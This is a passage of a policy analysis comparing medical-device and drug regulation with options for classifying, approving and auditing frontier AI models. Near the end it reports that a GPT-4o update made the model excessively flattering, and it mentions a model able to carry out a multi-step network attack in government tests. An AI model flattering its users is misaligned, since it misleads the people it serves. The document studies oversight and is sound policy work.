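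Biosafety levels are in one way a better precedent than device classes, because they depend largely on what a laboratory handles rather than on what it hopes to achieve. But a laboratory normally knows which pathogens it handles, while a developer has to test its model to find out what it can do. The schedule also looks optimistic, because the IMDRF allows 18 to 24 months for one document even though its working groups don't have to reach agreement with intelligence agencies.

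Congress has other options. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three federal proposals in early December. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would require models to meet safety standards set by the government, although most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, contains no binding federal safety standards. China is also preparing a scheme. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, its national committee for cybersecurity standards, has an appendix of principles for grading AI risks. The world may therefore end up with several scales, each intended to be the common one.

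### Three hard cases

A developer can often get better answers from a model by letting it work longer on a problem before it replies. Caputo points out that the compute thresholds count only training, so they miss this extra computation at run time. A regulator would have to stretch the AI Act's phrase about cumulative training compute quite far to include it. Sorting by use also misses the improvement, because a model used for tutoring stays in the same class however long it computes. Capability tests can detect it, but only if the testers let the model compute for as long as a determined user would. A model might fail a hacking test on a budget of one dollar and pass it on a budget of a thousand. Any class based on such a test should state the budget, and somebody should repeat the test as computation gets cheaper.

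The second case is a small model that its developer trains on a larger model's outputs, a method called distillation. The small model may acquire much of the larger one's ability in a particular field while the computation used to train it stays well below the threshold. Legislators could add the larger model's computation to the total, but that would also cover weak models that had learned little more than its writing style. Testing the small model's capabilities is better, but someone has to know the model exists and pay for the tests. Caputo expects more companies to reach the frontier as developers move beyond sheer scale, in which case regulators could no longer watch only a few well-known companies. Sorting by use would still work for a finished product, such as a distilled model that marks exams, but it would not assess the model's other abilities.

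Suppose one model runs both a school tutor and an assistant for a biology laboratory. Neither a compute threshold nor a capability threshold can distinguish the two uses, because the model's training compute and capabilities are the same in both. If the model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, it is put in the same risk class for both uses, and the tutoring company may face precautions that seem absurd for homework. The precautions are more reasonable if a pupil can get the tutor to answer questions about virology.

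Sorting by use separates the two products but may rank them in the wrong order. If a school used the tutor's assessments to decide admissions, the AI Act would treat the tutor as high-risk, but laboratory assistance is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The tutor could therefore face stricter rules than the assistant, even if the assistant had fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens. That result is defensible for protecting applicants from unfair decisions, but not for preventing biological attacks.

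The proposed hazard levels would share most of the strengths and weaknesses of capability testing, since they concern the same kinds of harm. They would at least make companies use the same scale, so a distilled model from an obscure developer would have to meet the same standard as a famous model. Whether they would deal with run-time computation depends on tests that nobody has written yet.

### What carries over from device classes

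Regulators could readily apply the idea of graded duties to general-purpose models. The AI Act's chapter on these models has one main dividing line, between models with systemic risk and the rest, so a model just above the line faces much the same duties as the most capable one. Device regulators have four classes, so they can require somewhat more of a hypodermic needle than of a bandage, but less than of a heart valve. A frontier AI scheme could similarly require basic tests and incident reports at a lower level, and outside testing or tighter security at a higher one.

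Published sorting rules can also work for general-purpose models. A device manufacturer classifies its own device, which saves the regulator a great deal of work, but it uses rules it did not write and has to justify the result in a file that others can read. AI developers now both write the rules and apply them. Having a public body write the rules, while developers still apply them, would be a fairly modest reform.

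One objection is that such rules would soon be out of date. The American Enterprise Institute argues that lawmakers should start by requiring disclosure, because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology. This is a serious problem for a fixed number such as 10²⁵, but less so for a question such as whether a model gives a novice substantial help with a weapon, because the tests can change while the question stays the same. The GHTF counted adaptability as an advantage of classification by rules, and it also let a regulator depart from the rules where experience with a type of device called for a different class.

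The power to reclassify on new evidence would matter more for frontier models than for devices. Under N12, a manufacturer re-evaluates the category when a change alters the software's stated use. Under N81, it should revisit the description of the software whenever it updates the product. Neither trigger is enough for a frontier model, which can become more hazardous without any change by its developer, since users may find a better way of prompting it or connect it to a new tool. Regulators would need to review a model's class after an incident or a surprising test result, and to lower it if the feared harm proved harder to cause than the tests had suggested. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reclassification could affect only the developer's later releases, not the copies already in circulation.

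### Can a capability take the place of intended use?

Deriving a class from one intended use does not transfer to general-purpose models. Under both the GHTF's rules and N12, a product with several uses takes the highest class that applies. Somebody will use a popular general-purpose model for something critical, so nearly every such model would land in the top class, and the classes would no longer distinguish between them. The developer could try to avoid this by writing a narrower statement of purpose. But the IMDRF advises manufacturers to be specific and avoid open-ended language in these statements, which is difficult for a company whose main selling point is that its product can be used for almost anything.

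A defender of device-style classes can reply that regulators could sort models by capability, as they sort devices by intended use. A capability such as "can guide a novice through making a known pathogen" is about as informative as the stated use of the stroke software. From it, a regulator can identify the harm, see what experiment to run and set a pass mark in advance. On this view, developers already have the beginnings of a classification system, and governments only need to standardise it.

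The reply is a good one for a short list of catastrophic harms. Its weakness is that a manufacturer decides on a device's intended use, while a frontier developer has to discover what its model can do. Viz.ai knew what it was claiming before it tested anything. A frontier developer may test for biology and hacking but miss an ability it never thought to look for, and a model may fail a test only because the testers prompted it in the wrong way. Viz.ai could also lower its N12 category by claiming less, because doctors would then use the software for less, but declaring a frontier model unsuitable for biology doesn't change what the model can do.

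Capability thresholds also miss ordinary harms. An AI tutor that teaches children wrong arithmetic would pass every test for weapons and cyberattack capabilities. A product's intended use is a better guide to such harms, so regulators probably need to classify models by what they can do and also classify each product built on them by its purpose. The EU already does a rough version of this with its separate rules for models and high-risk systems. Both classifications would still miss a dangerous ability that nobody had tested for if the product's stated purpose was harmless.

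## What must be shown before release, and should frontier models need approval?

People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually have drugs in mind. Before selling a new drug in the US, a company must prove to the FDA, with trials on people, that the drug is safe and that it works. The FDA also oversees medical devices, but most AI medical devices reach the market on much less evidence, because the manufacturer only has to show that its product is similar to an earlier one. Anyone who wants an FDA for AI should therefore say whether they want to copy its rules for drugs or its rules for devices.

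### Drug trials and device comparisons

Sullivan, Carpenter and colleagues discuss both systems in *AI Testing and Evaluation*, a Microsoft podcast. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote Microsoft's case study on drug testing, describes three phases of drug trials. Companies first give the drug to healthy people, mainly to look for toxicity. In Phase 2 they test it on patients with the disease, often comparing those who get the drug with those who don't. Phase 3 trials are large, randomised and very expensive, and often supply the core evidence for the FDA's decision. Even then, the FDA approves the drug only for a particular disease, dose and method of use.

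Aboy and Minssen list bench tests, performance standards and clinical studies as the ways to establish a device's safety and effectiveness before sale. How much of this evidence a manufacturer needs depends on the device's route to market. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 US authorisations of AI-enabled devices up to June 2026, including new versions of older products. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances and 40 were De Novo grants. Only 21 were premarket approvals, the route closest to drug approval.

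### How a 510(k) clearance works

The manufacturer has to take the FDA through a chain of comparisons:

1. It chooses a predicate from the devices already on the market.
2. It shows that the new device has the same intended use. If the use is new, the comparison ends there.
3. It compares the technology. The two devices may differ, but the differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. A new algorithm for finding blocked arteries can pass, because the main question is still how often it misses one.
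4. It submits test results to show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. For software, a study of stored scans may be enough.
5. The FDA either finds the device "substantially equivalent", in which case the company may sell it, or refuses. After a refusal, the company can request De Novo classification or apply for premarket approval. Since 2012, a company with no plausible predicate has been able to go straight to De Novo.

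Working this way avoids waste. If twenty companies make nearly the same thermometer, they should not each have to prove that taking a patient's temperature is useful. Alshahrani adds that heavy use of the 510(k) route does not in itself show weak oversight, since it is the standard route for moderate-risk devices of all kinds.

Each device in a chain may closely resemble the one before it, but the tenth may have little in common with the first. The FDA reviews each comparison, but nobody has to compare the tenth with the first. Alshahrani cites earlier research that found many AI devices trace back, through their predicates, to devices with no AI. If the evidence for the first device in a chain was weak, the evidence for later ones can be weak too.

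Viz.ai's stroke software is a better case. Its 2018 De Novo grant created a product code for radiology triage and notification software, and 27 manufacturer groups have since obtained 85 clearances under that code. Their software must meet the special controls that the FDA wrote for Viz.ai's, so it can't drift as far. But only 181 of the 1,553 clearances fall under codes created by a De Novo grant on the FDA's list.

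Comparison with a predicate is probably the worst part of device law to copy for frontier models. A developer could truthfully say that each new model is only a little better at hacking than the last. After five releases, the developer might be selling a model that no regulator would have accepted at the start. Fixed tests for a whole type of product, like the special controls, would transfer better.

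### What clearance shows about an AI device

A manufacturer can get a device cleared by showing that it has a familiar intended use and that it compared acceptably with its predicate in the manufacturer's tests, without showing that patients do better when doctors use it.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, tried to find out how often anyone had tested these devices' effect on patient outcomes. They took every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summaries, and searched PubMed for papers that mentioned a device together with outcomes such as death or hospital readmission.

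| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| A registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| A patient outcome as the trial's main measure | 3 | 0.2% |

The abstract describes all 34 trials as prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting the data, but the paper's breakdown lists 30 as prospective and four as retrospective. In 28 of the 34, the main measure was a substitute for patients' health, such as accuracy. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials, and 25 trials enrolled 500 people or fewer. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three trials.

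The title claims more than this method can support. The FDA's summary dates from clearance, so it would not mention a trial that began afterwards, and the PubMed search could find such a trial only if the paper named the device. A trial that counted deaths as a secondary measure would not be among the three either. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not search systematically for unregistered studies and had no comparison group of devices without AI, so AI devices may be no worse than others in this respect. But the shortage is too large for these gaps to explain. Even if the search missed nine out of ten trials with a patient outcome as the main measure, only about 30 devices, or 2%, would have one.

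Many more devices have weaker clinical evidence. According to Alshahrani, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found clinical performance studies for 505 of 903 devices. Such a study can show that software spots a clot on a scan, but whether the patient leaves hospital in better health also depends on what the doctors do with the alert.

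Abulibdeh and colleagues want manufacturers to test devices on varied stored data before clearance, on at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and on at least 2,000 patients at several hospitals afterwards. They concede that a company may have replaced the software by the time a trial ends. This problem would be worse for frontier developers, who may release several models in a year.

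### The US debate in 2026

The White House began considering approval for AI models after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because the model could find and exploit software flaws. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an executive order under which future models would be released after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The day before, in *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) had doubted that a president could order this. They examined the most likely statutes, including the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct industry for national defence, and found no secure basis for compulsory testing in any of them.

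The order that President Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker than Hassett's comparison suggested. He had postponed an earlier version less than two weeks before, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. This part of the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or "preclearance".

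But that same month, the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI significantly changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that both companies called the moves excessive. On 3 July, Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House AI adviser, nevertheless told the Financial Times, "There will not be an FDA for AI". PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) also quotes him complaining about a central agency that would require "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out".

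The administration kept to voluntary measures after that. It finished the testing framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). At the launch of the industry accord on 29 September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). In October, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for mandatory approval of frontier models before release.

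### The case for a veto

Carpenter calls the FDA a "veto player" because no drug can reach the US market without its agreement. He thinks the veto's main benefit is the evidence it produces. Without it, he told Sullivan and colleagues, companies would run fewer randomised trials, and doctors and patients would know less about which drugs work. Drugs would still be sold, but people would have less reason to trust them. He would like the public to worry less about the trade-off between speed and safety and more about whether people have good reason to trust the drugs they buy.

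AI devices offer a rough test of Carpenter's argument that companies mostly produce the evidence a regulator insists on. The FDA demands large trials for new drugs, and companies run them. It clears most AI devices by comparing them with devices already on the market, and Abulibdeh and colleagues could find registered trials for one AI device in forty. This pattern is consistent with Carpenter's argument, although software also differs from drugs in that it can be tested more cheaply, on stored data, and changes faster.

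Frontier developers test their models, but Chad Atalla, a Microsoft scientist also on the podcast, says that AI evaluation has no equivalent of Phase 3 trials. Testers can observe how a model behaves in a controlled setting, but they rarely follow what happens to people who use it for a year. Atalla doubts that each model's release could wait for such studies, which can take years, but he wants somebody to fund or require them in the background. A regulator with a veto could at least make developers pay for them as a condition of release.

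In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined "approval regulation", the model used for drugs, in which a government licence depends on a required minimum of experiments. They thought a simple version would suit frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, and responsibility is divided among the many parties that build and use a system. The risks can also spread to people who have never used the model, as when it helps someone break into a bank, whereas a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it. Carpenter and Ezell expected that better testing, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, could remove some of these difficulties.

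### Objections and replies

Officials who can refuse a release might delay a model to get a favour from its developer or to punish the developer for criticising them. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, therefore prefers independent standards and auditing to a regulator under White House control. In June, though, the government interfered with two companies' models without any approval law, which weakens this objection. A statute could set criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, whereas those companies faced demands they couldn't predict. But it would protect developers only if the agency's head could resist the president and the courts could rule before the model was obsolete.

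Approval would also cost money. Timo Minssen, who co-wrote Microsoft's device case study, told Sullivan and colleagues that high-risk devices can need years of trials costing millions of dollars, a serious barrier for small companies. Carpenter similarly noted that a drug's inventor often needs a partner with long experience of the FDA to get it approved. The largest AI companies already have the lawyers and security teams, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out, and critics fear these companies will shape the rules to keep others out.

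The usual reply is that only frontier models would need approval, and that a company able to train one can afford to have it tested. This is fair for most commercial developers, but less so for those who give their models away. Review before sale has evidently not kept newcomers out of the device market. Of the 559 manufacturer groups Alshahrani found on the FDA's list, 277 first appeared in 2023 or later. But nearly all of them came in through the 510(k) route, so this is weak evidence of what drug-style trials would do.

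What developers would have to prove about a frontier model is harder to define. A drug trial can count survivors, but AI has no agreed endpoint, the result a trial measures to decide whether a product succeeds. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that the science of assessing frontier models is not settled. Models soon reach the top scores on a test, and a certificate may not hold for a system that changes afterwards.

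Defenders of approval can answer that the FDA does not always wait for the final result either. It approves some cancer drugs on surrogate endpoints, such as tumour size, when patients have few other treatments. Carpenter accepts this but wants companies to follow up after approval. The method depends on knowing that smaller tumours go with longer lives, which researchers can check against patient records. Nobody has comparable records for catastrophes caused by AI. In cybersecurity, the tests more closely resemble the harm. Ball and Frazier report that the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, which is close to what a regulator wants to prevent. An approval scheme could reasonably start with cybersecurity and add other harms as the tests improve.

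The last objection is that approval at the point of sale would come too late. A drug does no harm in the company's warehouse, but a developer can use a model internally months before release, and a thief can copy it. Drug law has a partial answer, since a company must notify the FDA before it tests an unapproved drug on people, and the agency can stop the trial. An AI regulator could require security measures and basic tests before a developer uses a powerful model internally. But it would then need to know about models that the public has never heard of, which requires far more intrusive powers than checking products before release. The Council on Foreign Relations expects that a body with early access to every leading model would also be among the world's most valuable targets for spies.

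### Voluntary tests, a securities-style body or a federal agency

Ball and Frazier favour voluntary testing. Developers would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, two or three weeks with a model before general release, and the government would warn the organisations most at risk. Congress would not need to pass a law, and developers would have reason to agree because no company wants to be the one that skipped the test before a major cyberattack. But a developer that objected to the findings could release the model anyway.

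The chief executives of three leading companies have asked for something stronger. Axios compares their proposals, which all include outside testing before release.

| Proposal | Who would review models | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing, as in the June order | Federal agencies | No |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Not at first, but later yes |
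| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A federal agency like the one for aviation | Yes, from the start |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | A US-led international forum | By limiting access to models and markets |

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes an oversight body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that brokerage firms fund and that oversees them on behalf of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The new body would have independent experts on its board. It would decide which models count as frontier models by their scores on a set of benchmarks, and might update its tests every quarter. Companies would help design the tests at first, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass. Developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release.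 Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US.

At that stage the proposal is an approval regime, even if its supporters call it something else. It differs from an FDA mainly in who pays and appoints the reviewers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan, under which the new body would report to the SEC. The SEC seems an odd choice to oversee AI testing, but Fortune (2026) notes that it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory power to delegate to such bodies. The administration circulated a draft order and then let it stall, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

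Industry funding is the obvious weakness of a self-regulatory body. The Council on Foreign Relations compares it to the fees that credit-rating agencies took from the issuers whose securities they rated. Those agencies lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's rules require public members of its board to outnumber industry members, but public members can also develop conflicts of interest. The Council suggests paying for the standards entirely with money from outside the industry and letting companies fund the shared testing equipment. Steele (2026), in a Roosevelt Institute article on the lessons of financial crises, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies, but not as a substitute for public oversight. According to the consultancy EY, a draft federal bill would instead require audits by outside firms, transparency reports and incident reporting.

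A review also has to be visible to produce the confidence that Carpenter values. Anyone can read the FDA's summary for Aidoc's stroke software and see how the software performed in the company's study. By contrast, many details of the government's process for frontier models were still confidential in August, according to *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026). Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a full report on how a model attacks a network would help attackers. But a reviewer could still publish what it tested, the threshold it had set and whether the model passed.

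## What does a quality system audit check, and could AI developers be audited the same way?

Testing a device before sale shows how the submitted samples perform, but it gives a regulator little assurance about the thousandth pump off the production line or a later software update. Regulators therefore inspect the manufacturer as well as the product. They require the manufacturer to run a quality management system, and auditors visit to check whether staff follow the written procedures.

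US rules of this kind date from 1978. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* describes how the agency added design controls in 1997, after it traced about 44% of the quality problems behind 1980s recalls to design. For software, design errors accounted for over 90% of failures. Production checks alone can miss these errors, because a factory can build a badly designed device exactly as specified.

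### The working parts of ISO 13485

ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems, requires a manufacturer to decide what its product must do, write that down, and keep records that an outsider can check. It does not set performance targets for any device. Five parts of the standard matter most for software.

| Part | What the manufacturer must do | What an auditor may ask for |
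|---|---|---|
| Design controls | Write requirements, review the design at planned stages, and test that it meets them and works for its users | The requirement behind a particular test, and the result |
| Supplier control | Choose suppliers by set criteria and check what they deliver | The reasons for approving the firm that labelled the training scans |
| Document control | Approve documents before use and withdraw old versions | The approved procedure, and the copy an engineer actually uses |
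| Complaint handling | Record and assess complaints, and justify any decision not to investigate | A few complaints from the log, followed to the end |
| Corrective and preventive action | Remove the causes of problems, including likely future ones | Evidence that a fault has not come back |

A predetermined change control plan works inside this system, because the manufacturer makes each listed change under its own design controls.

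Under ISO 14971, the standard for risk management, the manufacturer lists the ways its device could hurt someone and estimates the probability and severity of each harm. It compares these risks with limits it set beforehand and reduces them where it can. The best remedy is a safer design, followed by a protective measure such as an alarm, and then a warning to the user. The notices Viz.ai added to its app in 2022 were warnings, the weakest of the three.

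IEC 62304 covers the life cycle of medical software. The manufacturer puts its software in class A if a failure could not injure anyone, class B if it could cause a minor injury, and class C if it could kill or seriously injure someone. Higher classes need more detailed design records and tests. For every release, the manufacturer also records the version of each component and the known defects that remain.

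### One software defect, from complaint to release

Suppose a hospital complains that its stroke software sent no alert for a patient with a blocked artery. The case is invented, but the steps that follow are the ones a manufacturer would take under the standards.

The manufacturer logs the complaint and decides whether it must tell the regulator. An engineer then replays the scan and finds that the algorithm never received it. The hospital had updated its scanner, which now sent images in two batches. The software's import module discarded any scan that looked incomplete and noted this in a file that nobody at the hospital could see.

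The root cause is that the written requirements covered complete scans but not partial ones, so nobody had tested what the module did with half a scan. MDSAP's *Nonconformity and Corrective Action Procedure* distinguishes a correction, which eliminates the problem somebody found, from a corrective action, which eliminates its cause. The correction here might be to restore the old scanner setting and warn other hospitals with the same model. For the corrective action, the company adds the missing requirement, makes the module wait for the second batch and warn staff if none arrives, and looks for similar gaps elsewhere.

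The team also revisits its risk file, where it had probably underestimated the chance of a discarded scan. Engineers work out what else the change could affect and retest those parts along with the new function. Someone with the authority to refuse the release then approves it, and the company records which hospitals received it. A few months later, the company checks whether scans are still being discarded.

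An auditor who picks this complaint from the log can follow it through most of the quality system without knowing how to read a CT scan. That makes audits practical, but it also means an auditor may miss a wrong medical judgement in the file.

### The US adopts the international standard

Until this year, a company selling in the US and Europe had to satisfy two overlapping sets of quality rules. On 2 February 2026 the FDA's new regulation took effect and made ISO 13485 the core of the US requirements. The FDA also replaced its old inspection method.

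The US kept some provisions of its own. American law prevails wherever it conflicts with the standard, and even manufacturers of devices exempt from most of the quality rules must keep complaint files. NSF's *FDA QMSR* (2026) describes the rest as a small set that the FDA retained or added to avoid gaps and conflicts with other US requirements. IntuitionLabs' *FDA QMSR ISO 13485 Inspection Playbook* notes that an ISO certificate does not replace an FDA inspection.

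Inspectors can now also read a company's internal audits, its audits of suppliers and the minutes of its management reviews. The FDA previously did not inspect these records because it wanted companies to criticise themselves frankly. The change gives inspectors useful evidence, but it may make managers more careful about what they write down.

### One audit for five regulators

Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), one audit can serve the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the US. It began as a pilot in 2014. FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* lists the EU, the UK, Singapore and a WHO programme as observers. Other countries, including South Korea and Mexico, are affiliates.

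The manufacturer hires an approved auditing organisation, usually a private certification company. Its auditors follow a public manual that links each task to a clause of ISO 13485 and to any extra national requirements. The audit must cover every member country where the manufacturer sells, according to Emergo by UL's *Medical Device Single Audit Program MDSAP Global QMS Progress* (2025). The audit report then goes to the regulators, and each makes its own decision. The FDA can skip a routine inspection, while Brazil uses the report to issue a certificate that higher-risk devices need before sale.

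Ordinary audits divide failings into major and minor, which is too coarse for five regulators with different laws. The programme instead grades each failing from 1 to 5, using a method from GHTF's *Nonconformity Grading System for Regulatory Purposes and Information Exchange* (2012). A failing starts at 1 if it affects the device only indirectly, as with document control or staff training, and at 3 if it affects the device more directly, as with design or complaints. The auditor adds a point if the failing has recurred, another if the company has no documented procedure, and another if a faulty device reached the market, up to a total of 5. If the stroke software company had no complaint procedure and had released the faulty version, the failing would score 5 even the first time it was found.

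The grade is a better measure of how serious a failing is than of how widespread it is. Under MDSAP's *Guidelines on the use of Quality management system*, auditors normally combine repeated examples of the same failing, so twenty mishandled complaints may appear as one finding.

The auditing organisation notifies regulators of the most serious findings within five days. In Brazil, the notice opens an investigation that can lead to an inspection or the product's suspension, according to slides published with Ishibashi (2026), in *Using MDSAP in reliance*. South Korea normally accepts the audit report in place of its own site visit, but sends inspectors after one grade 5 finding or two grade 4 findings.

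The regulators also check the organisations that carry out the audits. Before recognising an organisation, they review its documents, visit its offices and watch three of its audits, and they watch more audits later. If they find a failing, the organisation must propose a remedy and prove that it worked. The organisation can lose its recognition if the failing remains unresolved, according to MDSAP's *AO Nonconformity Process Flowchart*.

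Auditors carried out 31,426 of these audits in 82 countries between January 2018 and May 2025. By March 2026 the programme had 7,646 active sites, 53% of them registered with the FDA. Participating companies supplied 37% of the device lines imported into the US in 2025, and 59% of those in class III. Part of this growth is compulsory, because manufacturers need the audit for a Canadian device licence. In a 2024 Japanese survey presented by Ishibashi, 85% of respondents had been able to reduce on-site audits and 67.5% saw a cost benefit. These figures are good evidence that the programme saves work, but showing that it makes devices safer would take a comparison of fault rates at audited and unaudited companies.

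### Why the EU is only an observer

An FDA official gave a practical explanation in 2015, as FDAnews' *EU to Observe IMDRF Single Audit Program* reported. Every participant needed a confidentiality agreement with every other, and the EU then had 28 member states. EU law also requires notified bodies to carry out their own audits. They may take a single-audit report into account when planning regular visits, but they can't simply adopt its conclusions.

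The gap is narrowing slowly. In June 2026, EU officials told the programme's forum in Kyoto that they were comparing its requirements with EU law and drafting a joint report template. According to MedTech Europe's *Call to manufacturers* (2026), this work still needed time, and European regulators wanted to observe some combined audits. According to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices EU Commission proposes MDR and IVDR revision*, the December 2025 proposal to reform device law provides for the European Commission to take part in the programme. The EU long ago completed the two years as an observer that full membership requires.

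### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone while keeping files that described an approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received its implants before French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010.

TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that certified PIP, visited the company eight times between November 1998 and November 2008. It announced every visit, and PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that staff had hidden the evidence beforehand. The auditors did not examine PIP's business records or have an implant tested. Either check might have exposed the fraud, since PIP was buying far too little of the approved gel for the implants it sold. The FDA had sent PIP a warning letter in 2000 after inspecting its factory, but Europe had no system for acting on it.

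A Marseille court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body auditing a manufacturer had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. It did have to act if evidence suggested that a device broke the rules, but national law would determine whether it owed patients compensation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected the patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland in that case, but in 2021 the Paris court of appeal found the company negligent in its audits.

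The EU's 2017 device regulation requires annual audits and at least one unannounced visit every five years, during which the notified body must test samples. A lead auditor normally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Authorities from several countries also jointly assess the notified bodies.

Some of this may change under the reform proposal, which would allow more remote audits, make regular audits less frequent and limit unannounced visits to "for-cause" ones, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). This would save honest companies a good deal of trouble, but auditors would have no cause to make an unannounced visit to a company that hides its fraud well.

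### What frontier developers already have

Frontier developers have parts of a quality system, though no law combines them into one that an auditor can check as a whole.

| Device maker's system | Nearest equivalent for frontier models | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Design controls | Safety frameworks, with capability thresholds and tests before release | Developers can rewrite their own thresholds, and ordinary uses get less attention |
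| Supplier control | ISO/IEC 42001 controls on suppliers and data sources | Adoption is voluntary |
| Document control | Model reports and dated frameworks under the EU Code of Practice | Outside the EU, few regulators can demand the internal records |
| Complaint handling | User feedback and reports of serious incidents | No general duty to assess every complaint |
| Corrective action | The White House accord's promise to remedy issues | No agreed way to prove that a fix removed the cause |

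ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the closest thing to a general quality standard for AI. It requires organisations that build or use AI to assess their risks, consider the effects on people, audit themselves and correct failings. Outside bodies can certify that an organisation meets the standard, and Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. But each organisation sets its own objectives and decides which activities the certificate covers. A retailer with a customer-service chatbot and a company training a frontier model can therefore hold the same certificate.

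The European standards bodies have drafted a more demanding standard, prEN 18286, which they opened for comment in October 2025. It supports the AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk systems have a quality system. General-purpose models as such fall under a different chapter of the Act, so their developers could borrow from the standard but would not have to follow it.

The Code of Practice covers governance at frontier companies more directly. Signatories must assign responsibility for systemic risks, give the responsible staff enough resources, and normally have independent evaluators test what their models can do. An auditor like those used for medical devices would instead check whether the developer followed its own rules when testing models and deciding whether to release them. A regulator would want both the evaluation and the audit.

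Corrective action is the hardest part to copy. In the stroke example, an engineer could find the missing requirement. With a neural network, often nobody can tell which training examples caused a fault, and retraining to remove it may introduce another. A developer can still correct its process. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. It later acknowledged that its release tests had not measured flattery and that some expert testers had felt something was off. Withdrawing the update was a correction. OpenAI then promised corrective action in the form of changes to its tests and approvals, but no outside auditor had the job of checking whether those changes worked.

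### Auditing under the White House accord

Six companies have now promised to hire auditors. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes their September accord, which has four layers. A company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, empower an internal team to check that the controls work, bring in an independent "auditor or evaluator", and send the reports to an independent board committee.

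*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the September terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies agreed dates for these promises in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX are each to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a first board committee meeting. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

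The companies hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, which is an odd order. The auditors are supposed to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", but each company decides what it intends, so two companies could both pass while running very different controls. Device auditors have a public manual and a common grading scale, and without something similar nobody could compare the reports of six AI auditors.

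### What an audit could and could not establish

An auditor with full access to a frontier developer's records should be able to tell whether the company ran the tests in its framework, whether it ran them before release, and whether it tested the same version it released. The auditor could also find out whether anyone moved a threshold after seeing a result, who approved the release, and whether the safety team's objections reached that person. Access logs could show whether staff had bypassed the controls on copying the model. The public now mostly has to rely on the companies' own statements about these matters.

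A well-run process does not show that a model is safe. A developer might plan, run and document a biology test impeccably, but make the test too easy to reveal what a determined user could achieve. An auditor could also confirm that the developer recorded its risk estimates, but would find it hard to check whether they are right, given the lack of records on AI catastrophes.

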